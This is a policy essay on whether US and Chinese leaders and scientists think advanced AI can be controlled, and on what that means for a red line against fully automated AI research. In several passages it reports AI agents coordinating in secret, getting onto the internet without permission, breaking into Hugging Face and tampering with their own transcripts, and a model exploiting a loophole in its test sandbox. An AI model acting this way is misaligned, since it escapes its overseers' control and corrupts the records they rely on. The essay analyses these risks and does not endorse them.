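# American and Chinese beliefs about whether advanced AI can be controlled, and what they mean for a shared red line

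## The red line and the beliefs it depends on

Developers in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and they increasingly use AI to build the next ones. The last step in that process would be AI systems that do the research on their own. Some American strategists want states to treat this step as a red line, an act that one state warns another it will answer with a penalty or with force. They argue in part that such research might produce systems nobody can control, which would endanger both countries no matter which one did it. That argument can persuade a government only if its leaders believe in the danger, and it isn't obvious that people in Washington and Beijing believe the same thing.

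### AI that builds AI

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems with little or no human work. It is also called recursive self-improvement, which Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) use "automated" more loosely in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They apply it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and keep "full automation" for AI systems driving the entire process. The proposed red line concerns full automation.

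No laboratory has reached that point yet, but they have come a good part of the way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the companies' figures. At Anthropic, the AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI was doing 1% of the company's research and development while people supervised it only in broad terms, and by August it was doing 26% in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The company aims to have an AI researcher that can set its own questions by March 2028.

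People disagree about what would happen after full automation. One possibility is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving their successors. Diminishing returns would work against this, because discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a quantity called the returns to research effort, r. If r is below 1, progress slows even with AI doing all the work. If r equals 1, progress holds steady, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. The best estimates they could find, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. AI would then advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

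"Nothing else got in the way" is doing a lot of work there. If experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, the explosion probably doesn't happen, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that point mixed. But if it did happen, it could lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general, which is a much weaker idea.)

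Oversight could weaken even without a full intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers already struggle to understand everything current systems produce, and that if AI did most of the work, they would have fewer human-readable outputs and less time to read them. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research also lose the expertise to spot its flaws. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could then corrupt the training of its successors.

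They can point to an incident that OpenAI made public in July 2026. The company had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the laboratories are responding to this sort of behaviour in the wrong way, because handing AI development to AI necessarily reduces human oversight. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The outcome all these people have in mind is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct,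 restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes.

### Two reasons to sabotage a rival

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a superpower would threaten to sabotage any rival project that sought to turn a lead in AI into an irreversible advantage, and would carry out the threat if necessary. They called the resulting deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

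They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research as distinct from the AI-assisted kind now under way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how the threat would work. States would spy on each other's laboratories, prepare cyberattacks on data centres and escalate their sabotage as their alarm grew. They could also physically attack the data centres, since such large and hot sites are hard to put underground. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on pre-emption, disabling a rival's project before it delivers anything.

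*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some practical requirements for any such line: other states must be able to monitor the forbidden activity, and the deterring state must communicate the line clearly and have both the ability and the will to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that lines can start vague and that talks or early acts of sabotage can clarify them. Whether the threat deters the other side also depends on what that side thinks it would gain by crossing the line.

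Hendrycks and Khoja give two different reasons for acting, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same two incentives behind MAIM. One is the fear that a rival will build advanced AI, keep control of it and gain decisive power. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A state can have this fear without doubting that AI can be controlled. If anything, the fear assumes control, because a rival couldn't use a system it no longer controlled to win wars.

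The other reason is fear of losing control of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that if a state let AI design its own successors with minimal oversight, even its allies would have reason for grave concern, since the resulting AI could threaten them too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same distinction between takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls it.

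Fear of losing control of AI and fear of Chinese dominance can lead to opposite reactions to the same advance in safety. Suppose Beijing could prove that its most advanced AI would obey its operators perfectly. An American official who feared loss of control would be relieved, but one who feared Chinese dominance would be much more frightened and would not want to help China reach that point by sharing safety techniques.

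This is why only fear of loss of control can support a shared-danger red line, one that both states accept because each believes that a crossing by either would endanger both. A government that feared its own systems would stay behind the line even if nobody could find its AI projects. A government moved purely by fear of dominance wants its rival to stay behind the line, but has no reason of its own to do the same and some reason to cross first. Two such governments might still hold each other back for a while with threats, but this truce would last only as long as each could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

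A government can, however, doubt that its rival will keep control of advanced AI while trusting its own engineers completely. It then has a reason to stop the rival but not itself, which in practice looks a lot like fear of the rival's dominance. The danger is shared only if each side also doubts its own control.

### Five questions inside one phrase

"AI can be controlled" sounds like a single claim that people accept or reject. It bundles at least five questions:

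1. Will automated research soon yield systems far beyond people?
2. Would these systems escape control by default, that is, if developers did nothing special to prevent it?
3. Can methods of control be ready in time?
4. Can the rival control its own systems?
5. What does the rival believe?

Informed people disagree about the speed of progress, and more data may not settle the disagreement. At the Georgetown workshop, some participants expected AI to take over a growing share of the research until human involvement fell towards zero. Others expected this automation to stall because each further gain would take too many resources. Still others thought progress would remain limited by what AI cannot do, such as inventing whole research programmes, or that people would keep finding new kinds of work that only they could contribute. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away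 the others' evidence. For example, when an AI fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, one expert sees a deep limitation and another sees a software problem that will soon be fixed.

Opinion is also changing on escape and on methods of control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and be made safe, but in September 2026 he said there was now a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). More hopefully, Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research along with everything else.

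Automated research leads to loss of control by this route only if the leap comes, the systems are the kind that escape by default, and the methods arrive too late. The overall chance is therefore the product of the answers to the first three questions, and two people can agree on it for different reasons. In an invented example, someone who puts the chance of the leap at 30%, escape by default at 90% and late methods at 80% ends up at about 22%, and so does someone who puts them at 90%, 80% and 30%. Evidence that research is slowing down would reassure the first person a little more, but it wouldn't affect the second person's main hope, which is that safety research will succeed if it has enough time. A red line that gives that research more time matters far more to the second person.

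A control optimist is a party that thinks advanced AI can be kept under control in time, and a control pessimist is one that thinks it probably cannot. A party may be optimistic because it doubts that AI will leap in capability, doubts that AI would escape human control, or trusts engineers to keep it under control.

The last question on the list concerns a second-order belief, which is what one side believes about the other side's beliefs. The other four concern first-order beliefs, about AI and the people building it. MAIM depends heavily on one second-order belief. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert as American ones to the strategic importance of AI and to the dangers they describe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique of MAIM, also lists among its premises that the major powers understand where superintelligence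 leads. That may be true, but it is an assumption, and a state that is wrong about what its rival understands will misread what the rival does.

Suppose two officials from rival countries both tell a conference that AI must stay under human control. One runs an industry ministry and sees automated research as a productivity gain that will soon be limited by shortages of chips and data. The minister believes that AI misbehaves like any other software, that engineers will deal with this through testing and off switches, and that the rival's engineers are about as good. The minister assumes the rival's leaders know all this, and so concludes that their talk of catastrophe is a tactic to slow other countries down.

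The other official is a defence adviser who expects AI systems far more capable than people within a few years, thinks they would escape human control by default, and doubts that anyone in either country will find a way to prevent this in time. The adviser also assumes that the minister's government privately agrees.

The minister thinks "must stay under human control" is a rule that a competent ministry can enforce. The adviser thinks it is a condition nobody yet knows how to meet, which implies not building the AI. The minister would therefore see a proposed red line on automated research as a trap, while the adviser would see it as self-preservation. When the minister's country automates its research, the adviser will assume its leaders know the danger and are gambling anyway, presumably for dominance, even though the minister believes the AI can be controlled and is pursuing ordinary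 industrial policy.

Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The statement asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The text, which Anthropic's Jack Clark reprinted in full, warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The Decoder noted that the signatories don't agree with each other.

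### Whose belief?

"China thinks" and "America thinks" are shorthand, and sometimes misleading, because the leaders, ministries, armed forces, laboratories and scientists within a country know and want different things. Among people prominent in the American debate alone, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* found estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe running from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% down to Yann LeCun's view that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. No gap between two national averages could be much wider. Elon Musk has said around 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%, and both run companies that build the technology. These figures don't all measure the same event, and Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10% to 20%, calls such numbers wild guesses.

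The best evidence on how belief varies with a person's position comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to it and said their bosses encouraged them to discuss it. Academics were more doubtful, and one said raising the subject could get a person derided as a crackpot. The researchers also disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, although nearly all favoured more transparency.

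One interviewee, a professor from China, said that people on the Chinese social network Weibo don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies mainly want to use AI to make money. This casts doubt on the assumption that Chinese analysts see what American analysts see. But it is one professor's impression, from a small, non-random sample (the researchers invited 182 people), and the researchers call their international findings speculative. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, holds a view closer to Hinton's than to the one the professor described on Weibo. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes his warning that AI which copies and improves itself could threaten humanity's existence.

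A red line depends most on the beliefs of the few people who could order a project to cross it or order an attack on a project that had crossed it. Other people's views matter to the extent that they influence those few, which is hard to judge from outside, especially in China.

So all the evidence is indirect, and each kind can mislead in a different way. Official statements show what a government is willing to say publicly, which may differ from what its leaders think. Readouts, the governments' own published accounts of meetings, are most useful in pairs, because a sentence that appears in only one shows something the other government did not want to endorse publicly. Translation can also mislead, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern runaway systems, hackers or political stability. Surveys of scientists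 measure what experts think, but not whether anyone in power listens to them. Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often held with their governments' knowledge, allow more candour, but the participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf.

A government's actions are ambiguous evidence of whether it thinks advanced AI can be controlled, even though acting demands more of it than talking. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects, and "Pacing the Frontier" says countries face the same pressure. A state that races may therefore be as frightened as one that doesn't. Precautions are also ambiguous, because a government that locks down its best models may fear that a spy will steal them or that the models will escape on their own. The strongest evidence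 that a government doubts control would be an act that puts it at a disadvantage and makes little sense otherwise, such as limiting automated research in its own laboratories and keeping to that limit while its rival presses on.

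## What American and Chinese officials say

In public statements, China's leaders sound more worried about AI than America's do. Xi Jinping has called on states to prevent a loss of control over AI. But he also wants it to develop quickly, and when prominent Americans called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing dismissed some of their warnings as fearmongering. Donald Trump has rejected global rules for AI, and Vice President JD Vance has mocked "hand-wringing about safety", though the American record is more mixed than these well-known statements suggest.

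### Warnings to the world

Chinese diplomats have talked about losing control of AI for years. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and later statements. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its list is a good guide to what officials have said, but a poor guide to how typical those statements are, because MIRI chose them to show that Beijing would cooperate.

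At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that continued "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. He wanted rules under the United Nations so that AI would turn out to be a treasure cave and not a "Pandora's Box". The speech is vague about which dangers he meant, though advocates of AI safety often quote it. Ding blamed competition between states, and an official who worried only about AI weapons could have said the same thing. He also suggested that safety allows a country to go faster, comparing it to a car's brakes, without which nobody dares to press the accelerator.

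Xi was more explicit on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance. Xi said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", "we must" keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In MIRI's English text, he then lists laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response as ways to keep AI "always under human control".

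Xi, a head of state, names the danger explicitly, but it is much less clear how likely he thinks it is or how hard to prevent. Governments also prepare monitoring, early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, which they expect to get through if officials do their jobs. In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily.

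Two days later the website of *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published a commentary on that line, 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the thousand-li horse of AI run both fast and steadily"). The unnamed commentator wrote that being steady without speed is stagnation, while being fast without steadiness is reckless. The commentator listed the risks as algorithmic bias, information bubbles and misuse of data, none of which involves losing control of an AI system. A commentator for Xinhua, the state news agency, kept closer to Xi's wording, writing in 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) that AI should be a "trusted tool" and that governments must take seriously the risks that arise within the technology as well as those from its use.

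Xi evidently accepts that control could fail, but he talks as though governments can have control methods ready in time without slowing down. That makes him a control optimist on the third of the five questions.

### Warnings inside the Party

Chinese officials write differently for one another. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on AI in the journal of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Chen's ministry oversees foreign intelligence and the secret police. The first of the essay's six risks is that AI is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen meant that hostile forces can now use fake videos, generated text and automated commenters to spread rumours and stir up conflict at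 very low cost.

The financial site 金融界 reprinted the list under the headline *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks"). The six risks are political security, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technological monopolies, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, under cyberattacks. He complained under leaks about Chinese users who feed sensitive information to foreign AI products. None of the six headings is AI escaping human control, and most of the dangers come from somebody using AI against China.

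Chen called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. That expresses a fear of dominance, but it doesn't show that Beijing discounts loss of control. Chen's focus on spying is natural for a spy chief, and the day after his essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released a framework that identifies loss of control as a core risk. Chen's opinion still matters more than most, because if Washington ever threatened to sabotage a Chinese AI project, his ministry would probably help judge whether the threat was real and how to respond.

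Party journals have also printed conflicting accounts of whether AI is the kind of thing that could escape human control. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, wrote the opening essay in a collection for *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?") (杨, 2026) describes AI as a production tool with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. Yang thinks the panic about machines replacing people is confused and could lead to strategic misjudgement. The editors offered the essays "for readers' reference", a way of printing them without endorsing them.

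But Yang's view soon appeared in a more important publication, so it was not just one professor's. Yang wrote that AI remains in essence materialised labour and an extension of human intelligence, however ingenious the algorithm and however vast the computing cluster. Five weeks later, *Qiushi* itself printed almost exactly the same sentence, with a few words added about model architecture, in Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"). Wen Ping is a pen name for commentary. Wen Ping may have copied Yang, or both may have drawn on a stock of approved phrases.

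Wen Ping worries that people will lose control by giving it up, which could happen without any AI resisting its operators. He describes people who stop exercising their own judgement and defer to algorithms, and a public that can't understand or question the systems that distribute information and opportunities.

Neither article really addresses the danger that worries MAIM's proponents, because a system can escape control without having a mind of its own. Another commentator, Zhong Yan, explained this on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. 钟言 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly going out of control?"), borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which consumes the whole planet without any malice. Hundreds or thousands of small steps, each harmless enough, can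 add up to a path its designers never imagined. Zhong Yan cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk and Yann LeCun's objections, and concludes that more and more people see the risk as real.

The most striking text is 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan. Most of it is conventional, with long passages on the gap between rich and poor countries and the slowness of international bodies. One paragraph covers deepfakes, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then writes that, more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

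How strong this statement is depends partly on translation. The usual Chinese term for an intelligence explosion is 智能爆炸, while 爆发 is a looser word for an outbreak or burst. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers took the statement in the looser sense. I don't think the word used for the speed changes much about the shared danger, since the rest of the sentence is about AI acquiring the wrong goals and endangering humanity.

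The article ran in the printed issue of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, so it carries more authority than Zhong Yan's web commentary or Yang's essay. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called its language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But Qing Yuan gives no post or employer, and the name is probably a pen name like Wen Ping's. The article also ranks well below a speech by Xi or a Central Committee document. Its publication shows that the editors thought the claim acceptable for Party members to read and repeat, not that policy has changed.

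Qing Yuan's proposals are also much milder than the article's warning. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but does not say what they would forbid, and wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive subjects like climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic, but it delays cooperation on the threat to human survival.

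Even so, this text comes closer than any other Chinese text here to the premise of a shared-danger red line. Qing Yuan says that these risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone. In mid-July *Qiushi* was describing AI as a tool and an extension of human intelligence, but by November it had printed a warning about models with goals of their own. Xi's speech and the Hugging Face break-in both happened in between, and either could have made the subject easier to raise.

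### Whose control, and over what?

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", which makes all these texts harder to read. In June 2026 the Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, published *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), a title that could mean protecting AI development with a high level of either. The article opens with national security and quotes an instruction Xi first gave the Politburo in 2018, which told officials to protect the people's interests and national *anquan*, and to make sure that AI was *anquan*, reliable and controllable. An English translator has to write "security" the first time and will probably write "safe" the second, but a Chinese reader sees the same word both times and needn't separate the two ideas.

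"Controllable" is similarly ambiguous. When Yang calls for "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) AI development, he means Chinese chips and software that foreign governments can't cut off. A model could meet that standard and still resist being shut down. So an official who promises "safe and controllable AI" might mean a system that obeys its operators, a system that hackers can't get into, or a supply chain that doesn't run through the United States.

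The term "human control" rules out control by machines but leaves open which humans are in charge. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its own political control. Chen's essay supports this. A chatbot that does exactly what its users ask and helps them to organise protests is under human control, but Chen would see it as a threat to political security. If a censorship system worked flawlessly while hiding from its engineers that it had copied itself elsewhere, it would raise no concern under Chen's first heading, although it would be much closer to what Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

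In military talks, the phrase usually has an even narrower meaning, that a person should take part in the decision to use force. Two governments could agree on that and still disagree about whether AI should be allowed to design its successors.

The Party's preoccupation with control could nonetheless help, because a government that tolerates no rival centre of power has an obvious reason to fear a machine that might become one. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, sees a narrowing window for talks on reducing the risk in Xi's interest in maintaining order. But the preoccupation with control could also make officials overconfident, since a state used to making powerful companies obey may assume that it can do the same with their software.

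### The American record

Vice President JD Vance set the tone for the Trump administration at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told heads of government and technology executives that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Much of the speech was a complaint about European regulation of American companies, so he was bargaining as well as giving his view of the technology.

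The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It also acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that their behaviour can be hard to predict. It recommends government research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods of control, mainly because the armed forces can't easily rely on systems they can't predict. The fear that such systems will escape rests on the same lack of understanding, though the plan does not go as far as expressing that fear.

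David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued on X in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence, but the leading companies' models were instead clustering at similar levels of ability. This is optimism on the first question, whether the leap will come. Evidence can overturn it, and the figures on automated research that Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026 count against it, although they don't show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

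Other officials have mostly talked about China or about who should make the rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Secretary of State Marco Rubio voiced fear of a rival's dominance in May 2026. He told NBC News that it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced chip technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog it", according to a review from Fudan University in Shanghai.

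Vance was more candid in May 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He weighed the possibility of losing control against the possibility of Chinese dominance and could not say which should take priority.

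Members of Congress have gone further. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. This is almost exactly the premise of a red line based on shared danger. At the same hearing Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese experts on what its title called the existential threat of AI.

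Unlike these legislators, the president could order an attack on a data centre or call one off. Trump's remarks on AI in November 2026 were mixed. At his talks with Xi in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", which jacquesthibs used as a headline. This was hardly a considered statement of policy, but Trump, who usually talks about AI as something for America to win, was acknowledging that there might be too much of it.

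### September 2026

Calls for a slowdown in September 2026 put pressure on both governments to respond. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) reproduces coverage of the episode from both countries. Within two weeks Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all called for slower work on frontier AI.

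Puel remarks that Chinese leaders and technology executives stayed quiet while their American and European counterparts spoke up. *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, did report the Anthropic researchers' warning that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, so they weren't keeping the news from the public. But the Chinese government dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering", and according to Thorbecke it saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

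A commentary in *Beijing Youth Daily* on 21 September gives a fuller version of this attitude, though a newspaper columnist doesn't speak for the government. In 于 (2026), *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding the 'deadly weapon'"), Yu Yongjie acknowledges that some models have broken out of their restrictions in experiments and says nobody should lightly dismiss the anxiety. But he argues that no technology has yet brought about doomsday, and that people decide what to build and whether to release it. He says Americans are frightened because their companies can buy political influence and nobody can restrain them, while Chinese people are calmer because they expect a strong state to correct any force that harms the public.

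This amounts to believing that loss of control is a real danger, but that it will happen only to the other side. Zhong Yan had suggested something similar in July, blaming the Hugging Face break-in partly on an American approach that left AI to the market, with too little attention to safety.

Trump also opposed a slowdown. According to Yu, he and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, held that nobody should stop an industry because of predictions with no scientific basis. Both governments turned down the proposal, Trump because he doubted the forecasts and Beijing because it doubted the motives of the people making them. Channing Lee writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026) that Chinese officials constantly talk about keeping AI under control but seldom accept that doing so might require going more slowly.

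The table sorts the main statements by the five questions from the background. A few fit more than one.

| Question | Chinese statements | American statements |
|---|---|---|
| Will automated research soon yield systems far beyond people? | Qing Yuan, November 2026: possible dangers during an "intelligence explosion" | Sacks, August 2025: the predicted rapid take-off has not happened. Trump, November 2026: "it may be too super" |
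| Would they escape control by default? | Yang, June 2026: AI is a tool without consciousness. Qing Yuan: models already show signs of slipping human constraints | AI Action Plan, July 2025: the systems' inner workings are "poorly understood" |
| Can methods of control be ready in time? | Xi, July 2026: keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" while AI runs fast and steadily | AI Action Plan: fund research on control. Vance, May 2025: unsure whether the US could pause |
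| Can the rival control its own systems? | Zhong Yan, July 2026: lax American policy could send AI off the rails | Tokuda, June 2025: any country might lose control. Rubio, May 2026: China could "leapfrog" |
| What does the rival believe? | Beijing, September 2026: calls to slow down are meant to hold China back | Vance, May 2025: China might not pause |

The third row matters most for a red line. Some of these officials think AI could escape, and several admit that they don't understand it, but none of them says that control methods will arrive too late. To someone who doesn't believe this, a ban on automated research looks like a large sacrifice for protection that better engineering might provide anyway.

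### Sincere concern or positioning?

Chinese warnings could express real concern, or they could be a way to look responsible, win over developing countries and make the United States seem reckless. Officials say some of the same things at home, where there is no foreign audience to impress, which is some evidence that the concern is real. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo to study AI's potential risks, and on 8 July 2026 he told a gathering of Chinese scientists that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident. Qing Yuan was also writing in Chinese for Party members. But Xi's domestic remarks are much vaguer than his Shanghai speech, and Qing Yuan's subject was global governance, so he may have written the article partly to support Chinese diplomacy.

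It also matters whose AI the officials warn about. Zhong Yan discusses an accident at an American company and blames American policy, which Beijing can do without admitting any fault of its own. Qing Yuan refers to "frontier models" without naming a country, so the phrase could cover Chinese ones. A warning in a Party journal would be much more convincing if it treated a Chinese model's escape as evidence of the same danger. A journal may have the chance to make that argument, since Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the closed environment where testers were assessing its hacking skills.

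The proposed remedies look the most like political positioning. Qing Yuan attacks export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and wants the United Nations and a new AI organisation based in Shanghai to play a large part in governance. China would want all of this even if AI posed no danger. But someone who sincerely believed that AI threatened everybody and that good regulation could deal with the threat would also want broad international rules and resent restrictions aimed at China.

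The charge of "fearmongering" could also come from a control optimist, who can take loss of control seriously and still think that Americans calling for a slowdown are exaggerating or trying to preserve their lead. On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing's concern about loss of control is real but ranks below development and political security, and that Beijing uses it when it is useful. This concern could support cooperation on testing and monitoring, but it is much less likely to support a halt to automated research in Chinese laboratories.

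American dismissals deserve the same suspicion, because countries have an interest in calling a race safe when they lead it and reckless when they are behind. Vance sounded dismissive in his Paris speech to European regulators but uncertain with an American interviewer, which suggests that the speech understated his doubts. Kratsios and Trump objected to international bodies making rules for American companies, and someone who fears AI could make the same objection. Of the officials who played down the danger, only Sacks gave a reason based on the technology itself.

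Statements that go against a speaker's interests are better evidence of what the speaker believes. Sanders has attacked large corporations for decades, so his alarm about AI companies is not very surprising. Hawley, however, was asking for federal testing while a president of his own party was trying to remove obstacles to AI development. Trump's "too super" also departed from his usual message, although it was an offhand remark to reporters and committed him to nothing. Chinese analysts who read only the Paris speech and the headlines from Shenzhen would probably conclude that Washington isn't afraid of losing control, and they would then have good reason to distrust an American proposal based on that fear.

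## What scientists and surveys show

Some of the best-known AI scientists in both countries talk about losing control of AI far more bluntly than their governments do. In 2024 a group of them proposed a red line on AI that improves itself. But the same few dozen people sign most of the joint warnings, and the surveys that might show whether their colleagues agree include very few Chinese researchers.

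### Joint declarations

The main joint forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track II meetings. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, 24 people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wanted to rule out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or mislead people about whether they might do any of this.

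The IDAIS line on self-improvement is close to the one MAIM's proponents want. It would bar an AI from copying or improving itself, or building new systems at least as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance. But a company could approve a fully automated research project, leave the AI to run it, and arguably stay within the line, because the signatories didn't define how much human work counts as assistance. Hendrycks and Khoja would want to stop that project even if everyone at the company had agreed to it.

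The signatories also wrote that holding these lines "is possible" with better governance and better technical methods. They called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which they would hardly have done if they thought control was hopeless. They feared what AI might do if developers took no special care, but believed that methods of control could be ready in time if governments made a serious effort.

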